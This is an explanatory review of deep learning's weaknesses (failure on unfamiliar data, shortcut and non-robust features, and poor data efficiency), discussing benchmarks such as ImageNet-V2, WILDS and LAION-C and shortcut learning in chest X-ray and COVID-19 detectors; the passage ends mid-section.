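# Three weaknesses of deep learning: failure on unfamiliar data, non-robust features and poor data efficiency

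## The three weaknesses and the idea of abstraction

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network, a program built from many layers of simple arithmetic units, learns a task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all use it. For more than a decade, researchers have reported three weaknesses in these networks. Their accuracy drops on data unlike their training data. They rely on features of the input that a small or irrelevant change can disrupt. They also need far more examples than a person does to learn the same thing. Many researchers suspect that these weaknesses are obstacles to abstraction in machines, roughly the ability to see what different things have in common and use that somewhere new.

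A hypothetical classifier that sorts photographs into cows and camels can illustrate all three weaknesses. It learned from thousands of pictures of cows, nearly all taken in green pastures, and it misclassifies a cow on a beach as a camel. It makes the same mistake on a pasture photograph it had classified correctly when the pixels are changed by amounts too small for a person to notice. It also needed thousands of pictures to learn to recognize cows, while a small child needs far fewer.

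### Training and testing

A network contains many adjustable values, called parameters, which usually start out random. Each training example pairs an input (a photograph) with a label ("cow"). The network turns the photograph into a score, say a 0.3 probability of "cow", and a loss function converts the gap between score and label into a single number, which is lower when the gap is smaller. With the common logarithmic loss, a score of 0.3 for a real cow gives a loss of 1.20, and a score of 0.4 gives 0.92. The training program then calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts each one a little in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this step, called gradient descent, over the whole collection of examples, often many times. *Deep social neuroscience*, a review that introduces the method to brain researchers, compares it to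 fitting the weights of a regression, but with a more complicated procedure because a network chains so many non-linear operations.

Nothing in that procedure refers to cows. Any pattern in the pictures that lowers the loss will do.

Developers want a low loss on all the photographs the classifier will ever receive, but they can only compute the average loss on the photographs they have. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls these two quantities by their standard names, the risk and the empirical risk. Developers train the network to lower the empirical risk, hoping that this will lower the risk too. To check whether it did, they split their collection at random before training, keep one part back, and measure accuracy on that part. A network that has overfitted, meaning that it has merely fitted quirks of its training photographs,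 will do badly on the part they kept back.

The random split gives both parts the same distribution, so any given kind of photograph is equally likely to turn up in either. Researchers call such test data in-distribution, and data from a different source out-of-distribution, or OOD. A good score on in-distribution data shows that the model has generalised from its training set to the distribution as a whole (Shanahan and Mitchell, 2022, *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*), but it doesn't show how the model will perform on any other distribution.

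Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if the future could differ from the past in any way at all, a learner could infer nothing about it from past examples. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight while the pictures stay the same. A learner that saw only unlabelled pictures could not detect the change.

But the random split also discards information. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Anyone who trains on the shuffled set can no longer see which patterns hold for every writer and which hold for only a few. Similarly, suppose that cows stand on grass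 in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Comparing the two collections shows that the link between cows and grass varies from place to place. Pooling and shuffling the pictures hides that variation, leaving only the evidence that grass is an excellent clue.

If 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels stand on sand, classifying the animals by the ground alone gives 90% accuracy on both the training pictures and the held-back ones, but gets every cow on a beach wrong.

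### The cow on the beach

The beach cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested the commercial image tagger ClarifAI on three photographs of cows. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a third cow, also by the water, the closest label was "mammal". A year later, Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the cow-and-camel classifier, explicitly as a thought experiment. Later work has confused the two. For example, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) wrongly credits Beery's team with training a network to tell cows from camels.

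Beery and colleagues offered the three photographs only as an illustration. Their experiment used pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten cameras, then tested it on pictures taken on other days by the same cameras and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training. It misclassified 19% of the animal pictures from the familiar cameras and 41% of those from the new ones, even though the region and species were the same. Researchers still use the dataset to test recognition in new places, as in *WildIng* (2026), a study of wildlife recognition across continents.

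A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model receives later. There are several kinds of shift. Here, x is the input and y is the label.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the right answer for any given input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, beach photographs may become more common, but the correct label for a cow on a beach is still "cow". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night.

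In a label shift, the proportions of the classes, p(y), change, while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of cows and camels faces a label shift when it is used in Switzerland, where camels are rare. If it still answers "camel" for half of the ambiguous images, most of those answers will be wrong.

In a concept shift, the link between input and label changes, so the correct label for the same photograph can change. For example, most people call all cattle cows, whereas a farmer may use the word only for a female that has had a calf. Dive into Deep Learning gives the examples of names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States, and diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which vary over time.

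Researchers use these terms differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, applies "concept shift" to the arrival of new classes, such as a zebra shown to the cow-and-camel classifier. *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* (2025) adds a correlation shift, in which a misleading link in the training data fails to hold in the test data. The cow on the beach is a covariate shift if the training set had no beaches, because the surroundings are new. It is a correlation shift if the training set had plenty of sand but always with camels, because the link between sand and camels no longer holds.

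When only the inputs have shifted, the textbook remedy is to weight each training example by how likely it is in the new data divided by how likely it was in the old. If beaches make up 10% of the new pictures and 1% of the old ones, each beach picture counts ten times. If the old data had no beaches, the ratio requires dividing by zero, and there are no beach pictures to weight. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift also breaks down when the training and test data do not cover the same inputs. If the training data has no beach pictures, it provides no earlier right answer to compare with the new one.

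### Cues that people see and cues that they do not

The concept of a feature helps explain why a network might call a cow a camel because of sand. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature could measure how furry the animal is, the share of green pixels, or some faint pattern across the whole image that no language has a word for. A network computes many features and combines them into its prediction.

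A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual test data but fails when an incidental cue no longer accompanies the label. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. All three pass a test on similar pictures, so such a test can't show which one the network learned. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because the network had learned position.

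Anyone who hears about the shortcut can see the cue in the picture and say that it is the wrong one, because grass does not make an animal a cow.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Ilyas and colleagues trace such errors to non-robust features. These patterns predict the label on ordinary photographs, but a change too small to matter to a person can reverse them. On their account, ordinary training does not distinguish non-robust features from robust ones, such as a tail or a pair of ears, because both lower the loss.

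People often treat shortcuts and non-robust features as the same thing because both work well on test data from the same source as the training data. But they fail under different conditions. Shortcuts fail on images like the unaltered photograph of the cow on the beach, where the unusual setting is plainly visible, while non-robust features fail on images like the doctored cow, which is still in its pasture and looks unchanged to a person. A network could in principle overcome one of these failures and still have the other. The distinction is partly a matter of vocabulary, since Geirhos and colleagues count nearly invisible patterns as shortcuts and consider adversarial examples at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning. Using separate names leaves open whether the two are one phenomenon, a question for experiments to settle.

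Large networks trained on much of the internet still rely on shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since replaced by newer versions. Each of the 124 test photographs contains something misleading, such as an open umbrella on a sunny day when the question is about the weather. The best models got 37.9% right, slightly below the 40.7% expected from guessing, while the 15 models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The team built the set from GPT-4o's mistakes, which selected for difficult questions, so the low score should be read with caution. GPT-4o had made 11,225 errors on the source questions, and human reviewers confirmed a misleading cue in only 194 of them. They reviewed only the 1,717 cases that GPT-4o itself had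 nominated, so the real share may well be higher. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) similarly found that models like CLIP, which learn by matching images to captions, remain vulnerable to misleading backgrounds, but that backgrounds caused only a small fraction of errors on an existing test built to expose this weakness.

### Thousands of photographs

Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A standard image classifier might learn 1,000 categories from a million labelled pictures, 1,000 per category. In 2018, Beery and colleagues treated it as common knowledge that learning algorithms were dramatically less data-efficient than people.

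It is hard to count the examples a child learns from, because a thousand looks at one cup could count as one example or as a thousand. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues, 2025) used head-camera recordings from 14 infants over 87 mealtimes to count how often objects from eight everyday categories came into view. One-year-olds form categories after meeting very few members, but the recordings showed the same few objects over and over, from many angles.

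A learner also brings priors to a task, meaning whatever it has before it sees the task's data, whether from design, evolution or earlier learning. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026) lists several that developmental psychologists credit for how quickly children learn, such as the assumption that a new word names a whole object and an alertness to what an adult is looking at. A parent who points and says "cow" relies on both. Networks have priors too. The star-and-moon network's design allowed it to learn position. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over an image.

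For networks, the most important prior today is pre-training, a broad initial round of training on a very large collection of data. Developers may follow it with fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, or with in-context learning, which places a few examples in the prompt and leaves the parameters unchanged. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) describes pre-trained image models that could recognise a new class from one to five pictures. Whether these models are data-efficient depends on whether one counts the pre-training data. Pre-training also doesn't guarantee good performance in new settings. The network in the wildlife-camera study was pre-trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, but its error rate still doubled.

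### Abstraction

Shanahan and Mitchell use "abstraction" as an umbrella term for three mental operations. The first is seeing a similarity, or making an analogy, which means noticing that two things are alike in some respects and concluding that they are alike in others. The second is forming a concept that has those things as instances. The third is applying the concept, which means recognising a new instance and inferring something about it that was not observed.

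Their example is Josie, who is five. Her mother drives her to nursery on weekdays, and she often walks to the shops with her father at weekends. From outings like these she has formed the concept of a journey, with a starting point, a path, obstacles and a destination. The concept leaves out details such as the colour of the car and who else is in the street. So when Josie plays a new computer game in which she must fetch a magic ring from a far-off castle, she looks for a means of transport and thinks the unicorn might carry her.

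Josie has never seen a castle quest or been driven to nursery by a unicorn. For Shanahan and Mitchell, a concept should be useful well beyond the situations in which the learner acquired it. A concept of "cow" that applies only in pastures does not meet that standard.

Shanahan and Mitchell wrote about deep reinforcement learning, in which networks learn by trial and reward, but they thought its shortcomings were those of neural networks in general: low sample efficiency, limited transfer to new tasks and poor performance out of distribution. They believed that all of these came from an inability to form sufficiently general abstractions. Four years earlier, Beery and colleagues had similarly suspected that vision systems matched patterns by rote instead of abstracting visual concepts. Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a single cause of many of deep learning's failures, and called it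 shortcut learning. These diagnoses address slightly different sets of weaknesses (Shanahan and Mitchell's list leaves out adversarial examples), and all of them concern networks that newer ones have replaced. It remains unclear whether the three weaknesses have one cause and, if they do, whether that cause is a lack of abstraction.

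## Accuracy on test data from new sources

The most direct way to measure how well a network performs on unfamiliar data is to change the test data without retraining the network. Some researchers collect new photographs, perhaps from another hospital or another year, while others alter existing test photographs, for example by blurring them. Accuracy usually drops in both cases, and much of the debate since 2019 has been about how to interpret the drop.

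### ImageNet, collected a second time

For about a decade, researchers compared image classifiers by their accuracy on one fixed set of ImageNet test pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set, ImageNet-V2, following the original procedure to match the first set as closely as possible. They took pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr in a similar period, paid workers on the same crowdsourcing platform to check them under the original labelling instructions, and kept 10,000.

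Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The model with the highest score on the old pictures, 82.9%, scored 72.2% on the new ones. Recht and colleagues estimated that the loss was equal to about five years of progress in the field.

Chance can't explain a drop that large, because with 10,000 pictures the random error is about one point either way. The results also count against a more worrying explanation, that researchers had inflated the scores by tuning their models on the same test pictures for so long. If they had, the later models, which came after more rounds of tuning, should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the early ones. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

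The remaining explanation was the pictures themselves. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidates from their pool, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. The new pictures were unintentionally a little harder, which was enough to make every model get another tenth of its answers wrong. Rohlfs nevertheless takes ImageNet-V2 as suggestive evidence of large and stable overfitting. The unchanged ranking is evidence against overfitting from reusing a test set, but all the networks could still have fitted quirks of their training photographs.

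### Blur, odd poses and new hospitals

ImageNet-V2 changed as little as possible. Other benchmarks of the period changed something on purpose.

In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet's test photographs with added noise, blur, simulated weather or digital damage such as heavy compression, each at five strengths. Networks trained on clean photographs had not seen such damage, so a good score meant that they could handle unfamiliar images. ObjectNet, from the same year, contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual poses and settings, and 113 of its categories overlap with ImageNet's. A critic later found problems with some of its labels, but after he allowed for them, networks were still substantially less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

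WILDS, a collection of tasks from 2021, tests models on changes in data that occur in practice. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes three of these tasks. In Camelyon17, a model looks for tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that supplied none of its training data, where staff stain and scan the samples differently. In FMoW, a model trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 classifies images from 2016 to 2018, and is scored on its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. In iWildCam, a model identifies animals in pictures from wildlife cameras not used in training, the problem that Beery and colleagues had posed.

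Robustness to artificial changes is easier to test than robustness to natural ones, because blurring a photograph is easier than collecting tissue from another hospital. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that a model's robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak guide to its robustness to natural ones.

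### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues argue that a comparison of models' robustness has to allow for how accurate each model was to begin with. In their example, model A scores 80% on the usual test and 75% on shifted data, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on the shifted data, but it lost 14 points and A only 5, so it isn't obvious which is more robust.

They take a large group of ordinary models, plot each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on the usual test, and fit a curve through the points. The curve gives the shifted accuracy one should expect from an ordinary model with a given standard accuracy. Effective robustness is what a model achieves beyond that:

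effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy the curve predicts

The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2 can serve as the curve:

predicted new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For model A, the prediction is 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6%. The model scored 75%, so its effective robustness is 6.4 points. For model B, the prediction is 79.7%, but it scored 76%, so its effective robustness is −3.7 points. The real models in Recht's test were much closer to the line. ResNet-152, a widely used network, scored 78.3% on the old pictures and 67.0% on the new ones, where the prediction was 66.7%.

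A straight line fitted to raw percentages goes wrong at the extremes. It would predict an accuracy below zero on the new pictures for any model that scored under about 18% on the old ones. One image-recognition method from before deep learning scored 35.1% on the old pictures and 24.1% on the new ones. The line predicts 18.8%, so the method looks more than five points more robust than expected. Later studies rescale both axes to spread out accuracies near 0% and 100%. On such a scale, a line through just two of Recht's networks, AlexNet and ResNet-152, predicts about 26% for the old method, which is above its actual score, so the apparent robustness disappears.

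A model can also gain effective robustness while losing accuracy on both the standard and the shifted data, if its standard accuracy falls faster. Adversarially trained networks did roughly this in Taori and colleagues' tests with neighbouring video frames. Taori and colleagues therefore also ask whether a technique raises accuracy on the shifted data.

Few techniques in 2020 passed both tests. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A ResNet-152 trained on images from 11,000 categories gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. Another network, trained on a Google dataset of 300 million images, scored −0.23, so more data alone was evidently not enough.

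### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues then tested how general the straight-line pattern was by training and testing more than 3,000 models, from modern networks to old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training picture. For many shifts, all the models fell close to one line. R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when every point lies exactly on the line, was 0.996 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.984 for the satellite images. For the wildlife cameras, it was 0.881 among networks pre-trained on ImageNet and only 0.536 among those trained from scratch.

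This pattern is called "accuracy on the line". Training a model for longer moved it along the line but not off it, as did increasing the amount of training data of the same kind from 1% to 80% of the full set.

Why should such different programs agree? Miller and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model. Picture two classes as two round clouds of points, centred at μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A classifier draws a flat boundary between them, at right angles to some direction θ. Its accuracy depends only on the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, measured in units of the spread:

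m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

Accuracy is Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. Now let the data shift. The distance between the centres shrinks by a factor α, the spread grows by a factor γ, and the centres also move a distance β in some random direction Δ. The new value is

m′ = (α/γ)·m + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)

In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand, so θ·Δ is close to zero and the last term nearly disappears. This leaves m′ ≈ (α/γ)·m for every classifier, however it was trained. Plotting new accuracy against original accuracy on suitably stretched axes therefore gives approximately a straight line. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy drops to about 82%, and one with 97.7% drops to about 92%.

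This is more an illustration than an explanation, because real photographs don't form round clouds. But it suggests when models should depart from the line. With adversarial examples, the adversary picks Δ after looking at θ, so the last term no longer vanishes. If a model's pre-training data contain information about the shift, θ is no longer independent of Δ, and the model can end up above the line.

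The linear trend did not always hold. On the tumour task, models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, the same as guessing, and 95% at the new one. Adding random noise to small photographs also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues changed the noise to vary in the same way as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93, as their theory predicts.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real data on which models that scored better on the usual test did worse on data from new sources. Developers commonly train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best score on the usual test. In cases like these, they discard the most robust version.

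### What the average hides

Many researchers took accuracy on the line as evidence that networks don't rely heavily on shortcuts, because the line mostly sloped upwards. They reasoned that if networks did rely heavily on misleading cues, the ones that exploited those cues best would score highest on the usual test and lowest on shifted data, so the line would slope downwards.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that the upward slope often results from averaging. Suppose, for example, that a better model gains 20 points on a quarter of the shifted pictures and loses 4 points on the rest. Its average rises by 2 points, even though it does worse on most of the pictures.

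To look for such cases, they gave each shifted picture a weight between 0 and 1 and used gradient descent to adjust the weights until they picked out a subset on which higher standard accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. For chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 across all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models with better overall scores did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or a widened centre of the chest. They also searched Beery's wildlife pictures, where the correlation was 0.89 across all the pictures from the new location but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000. That subset had half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the pictures left out of it showed bobcats in daylight, in the middle of the frame.

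An algorithm that searches for backwards relations might well find them in noise. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the pictures with one group of models and measuring the correlation with another. Random subsets of the same size kept the upward slope, and subsets of the most often misclassified pictures showed almost no relation, so the method wasn't just collecting difficult or mislabelled images. The hidden subset varied greatly in size, and in a set of sketches it was only about 250 of 3,929 pictures. The models ranged from older convolutional networks to early vision transformers, so the result concerns the same generation of networks in which the line was first found.

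### Networks trained on the web

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, departed furthest from the pattern. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. It can classify a photograph without training on the test's categories, by picking the category description that fits the picture best. In OpenAI's comparison, CLIP and a standard network trained on ImageNet both scored 76.2% on ImageNet's own test. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and the standard network 32.6%. That gap is far larger than the one or two points that Taori and colleagues had measured a year earlier. But on a new test set collected in the same way as CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, Miller and colleagues found CLIP only slightly above the line.

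CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, including its size, its training data and its use of captions. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences. In one experiment, they trained networks on ImageNet pictures with the captions that Flickr users had originally written, and found that the captions alone did not make the networks more robust. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from its more varied training pictures, which fits what Taori and colleagues had seen.

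A network trained on varied pictures may recognise a cow on a beach because it has learned what cows look like anywhere, or because its training data included cows on beaches. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue for the second kind of explanation. They searched LAION, an open collection of captioned web pictures of the kind used to train such models, and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed photographs like those in ImageNet-C. They argue that ImageNet-C is therefore no longer out-of-distribution for a network trained on LAION, and that a high score on it may only mean that the network has seen blurred pictures before.

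Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 by removing from LAION the pictures most similar to several standard tests, until what remained was no more similar to the tests than ImageNet is. CLIP models trained on the remaining pictures did worse on some of the tests but still did well overall. A year later they trained CLIP only on ordinary photographs, without drawings, paintings or other renditions, and it lost much of its ability to recognise objects in such renditions. A good part of CLIP's success with artistic styles therefore seems to come from having seen similar examples in training, but removing near-copies of the test pictures isn't enough to bring its accuracy back down to the old line.

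### Distortions that the web does not contain

Li and colleagues wanted to test web-trained models on kinds of images they could not have seen in training, so they invented six distortions odd enough to be rare even online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of tiny unrelated pictures with matching colours, another redraws it in short bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers cut from other photographs. They applied each distortion at five strengths to photographs from 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair. Nineteen people took the same test in a darkened laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to view each picture.

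The table gives some of their results, in percent. The ImageNet column is for clean pictures in 1,000 categories, and the LAION-C column is for distorted pictures in 16 categories. Random guessing on LAION-C would score about 6%.

| Model or observer | ImageNet | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, a very large vision transformer | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| ViT-B, pre-trained on the full ImageNet collection | 85.5 | 47.1 |
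| ViT-B, pre-trained on LAION by CLIP's method | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| ResNet-50, trained on standard ImageNet | 81.2 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2 |
| Best human observer | – | 55.2 |
| Average human observer | – | 47.0 |

The best network beat the best person by 12 points. Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift, because only a few years earlier people easily outperformed networks on distorted pictures. The distortions were probably new to all the web-trained models, so the result is also evidence that such models can do well on more than what they have already seen.

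The team tuned the distortions so that at the highest strength either people or one particular network would be reduced to guessing, so the overall comparison between people and machines depends partly on which distortions it chose. On the mosaic, the best person scored 58.0% and the best network 53.6%. Most of the machines' lead came from altered brightness and from pictures with most of the object covered up. At the highest strength the stickers hid about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the networks were using the bits of background still visible. A classifier that told cows from camels by the grass would also do well on such a test. The networks also tended to make different mistakes from the people.

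The two middle-sized transformers near the top of the table have almost identical ImageNet scores, but the one pre-trained on web captions did 11 points worse on LAION-C than the one pre-trained on ImageNet's own larger collection. They also differ in other ways, such as how finely they divide up a picture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pre-training data. Still, pre-training on web data does not guarantee robustness to strange pictures, and a model's accuracy on clean photographs is a poor guide to its accuracy on distortions such as the mosaic.

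Li and colleagues trained one large network on the distortions themselves, and its accuracy on the mosaic rose from 45.2% to 80.6%. The pictures therefore still contained enough information for much higher accuracy, but the network had not used it before this training.

### Names, numbers and typing errors

Testers can give a language model a reworded question with the same answer, or one with different details that requires the same reasoning. GSM-Symbolic, published in 2024 by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, used the second method. It turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates, so that the name and number in a problem about Sophie's 31 building blocks could be changed. Changing only the numbers lowered accuracy across the models of that time, all of which have since been replaced. Adding one sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer lowered accuracy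 by up to 65%.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller change: typing errors in the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. Each affected word had one error. With errors in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini. It fell from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small model from 2025 that reasons in writing before it answers, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had noticed the errors.

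GPT-4o mini lost about 7 points when the share of typing errors reached 5%, and only another 6 when it rose to 75%. This is a little strange, because one would expect the loss to build up more evenly if the errors only made words harder to read. A wrong letter can also change what a question means, such as when it falls in a chemical name, and a careful human reader would lose some marks for that too. The drop is therefore an upper limit on the loss due to brittleness. The reasoning model lost less than the other two, but it was also the most accurate to begin with, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

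Suresh and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on 650 million characters of text from simple children's stories. GPT-4 had written the stories, so they should contain no typing errors, and any misspelt word is out-of-distribution for this model. The researchers then used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's internal activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. As the share of misspelt words rose from none to all, the number of active features rose steadily, by nearly 30%. The number of active features also rose in Llama as its exam score fell. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar text activates spurious concepts, which then interfere with the model's output, but this correlation alone doesn't show that the extra features cause the wrong answers.

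### When nobody knows the training data

The team resorted to children's stories because it is hard to say what would be unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. The same difficulty affects nearly every test of a current system. A high score may mean that the model has generalised or that its training data contained something similar, and nobody can tell which without access to that data. LAION is open, so Li and colleagues could search it for blurred photographs, but they could not search GPT-4o's training data.

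Testers have therefore looked for indirect signs of unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues found that the statistics of their pictures differ more from LAION's than ImageNet-C's do. They also pointed out that models are less accurate on the new pictures, but this doesn't show that the pictures are unfamiliar, since even a familiar face can be hard to recognise in the dark.

When test pictures are selected for difficulty, the results depend partly on how they were selected. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from photographs that a ResNet-50 network had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while accuracy climbed steeply among stronger ones, so accuracy on it partly reflects how a model compares with ResNet-50. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for large models that handle both pictures and text, counts a picture as a candidate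 when a score for how well it fits its label falls below a cut-off. The gap between the benchmark's moderate and hard groups was 7.44 at the chosen cut-off of 0.05 and 1.73 at 0.005, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the cut-off. A low score identifies a picture that fits its label poorly, but models may still have seen that picture before.

Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on shifted data with its accuracy on familiar data. For a network trained only on ImageNet, the ImageNet test is the familiar data. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's training set, so the two tests may both be unfamiliar to it, or both familiar, and its effective robustness can't be interpreted in the same way as ResNet-152's. The model trained on children's stories avoids this problem because its developers know exactly what data it was trained on, but it has only 25 million parameters, and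 Llama 3.1 8B has about 320 times as many.

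## Failures observed in deployed systems

Benchmarks don't show how much the three weaknesses matter once people use a system. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers rebuilt X-ray models and tested them on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Those models were close to practical use, but most were not deployed. The clearest failures of programs already in public use come from the board game Go.

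### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a convolutional network on X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health, and kept those from a hospital network in Indiana for testing. They measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.931 on held-back X-rays from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

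At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. About 91% of the pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. When the team scored the network on each hospital separately, so that recognising the hospital no longer helped, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

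A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but the token wasn't necessary. On average, nearly three quarters of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

To test whether the pneumonia detector used the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

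The experiment leaves little doubt that the hospital cue inflated the score on the usual test, and much of the danger was that a doctor would have trusted that score of 0.931. It is less certain that the cue made the detector worse elsewhere, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the margins of error of its two scores overlap. The original network, trained on data from both hospitals, even scored higher in Indiana than the networks trained on either hospital alone, which scored 0.725 and 0.756.

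The problem remains even when a model is trained and used at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test images. The emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours, which the researchers discovered only when they looked through the images by hand.

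### COVID-19 detectors and the edges of the image

Early in the pandemic, developers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients. Several teams combined a collection of only COVID-19 cases with another that had none, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built detectors modeled on the published ones. Their positive examples were 408 X-rays from scientific papers and websites, and their negative examples were 112,120 X-rays from NIH. The detectors did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

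The team checked other explanations for the drop. Performance fell just as much with simpler networks, so network size did not explain it. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients whose lungs looked normal, but counting only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 did not close the gap either.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues. They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, and the edges of the image. Saliency maps are only suggestive, so the researchers also swapped the side markers between images. A marker typical of the COVID-19 collection raised the predicted odds of disease, and swapping markers had more effect than swapping random patches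 of the same size.

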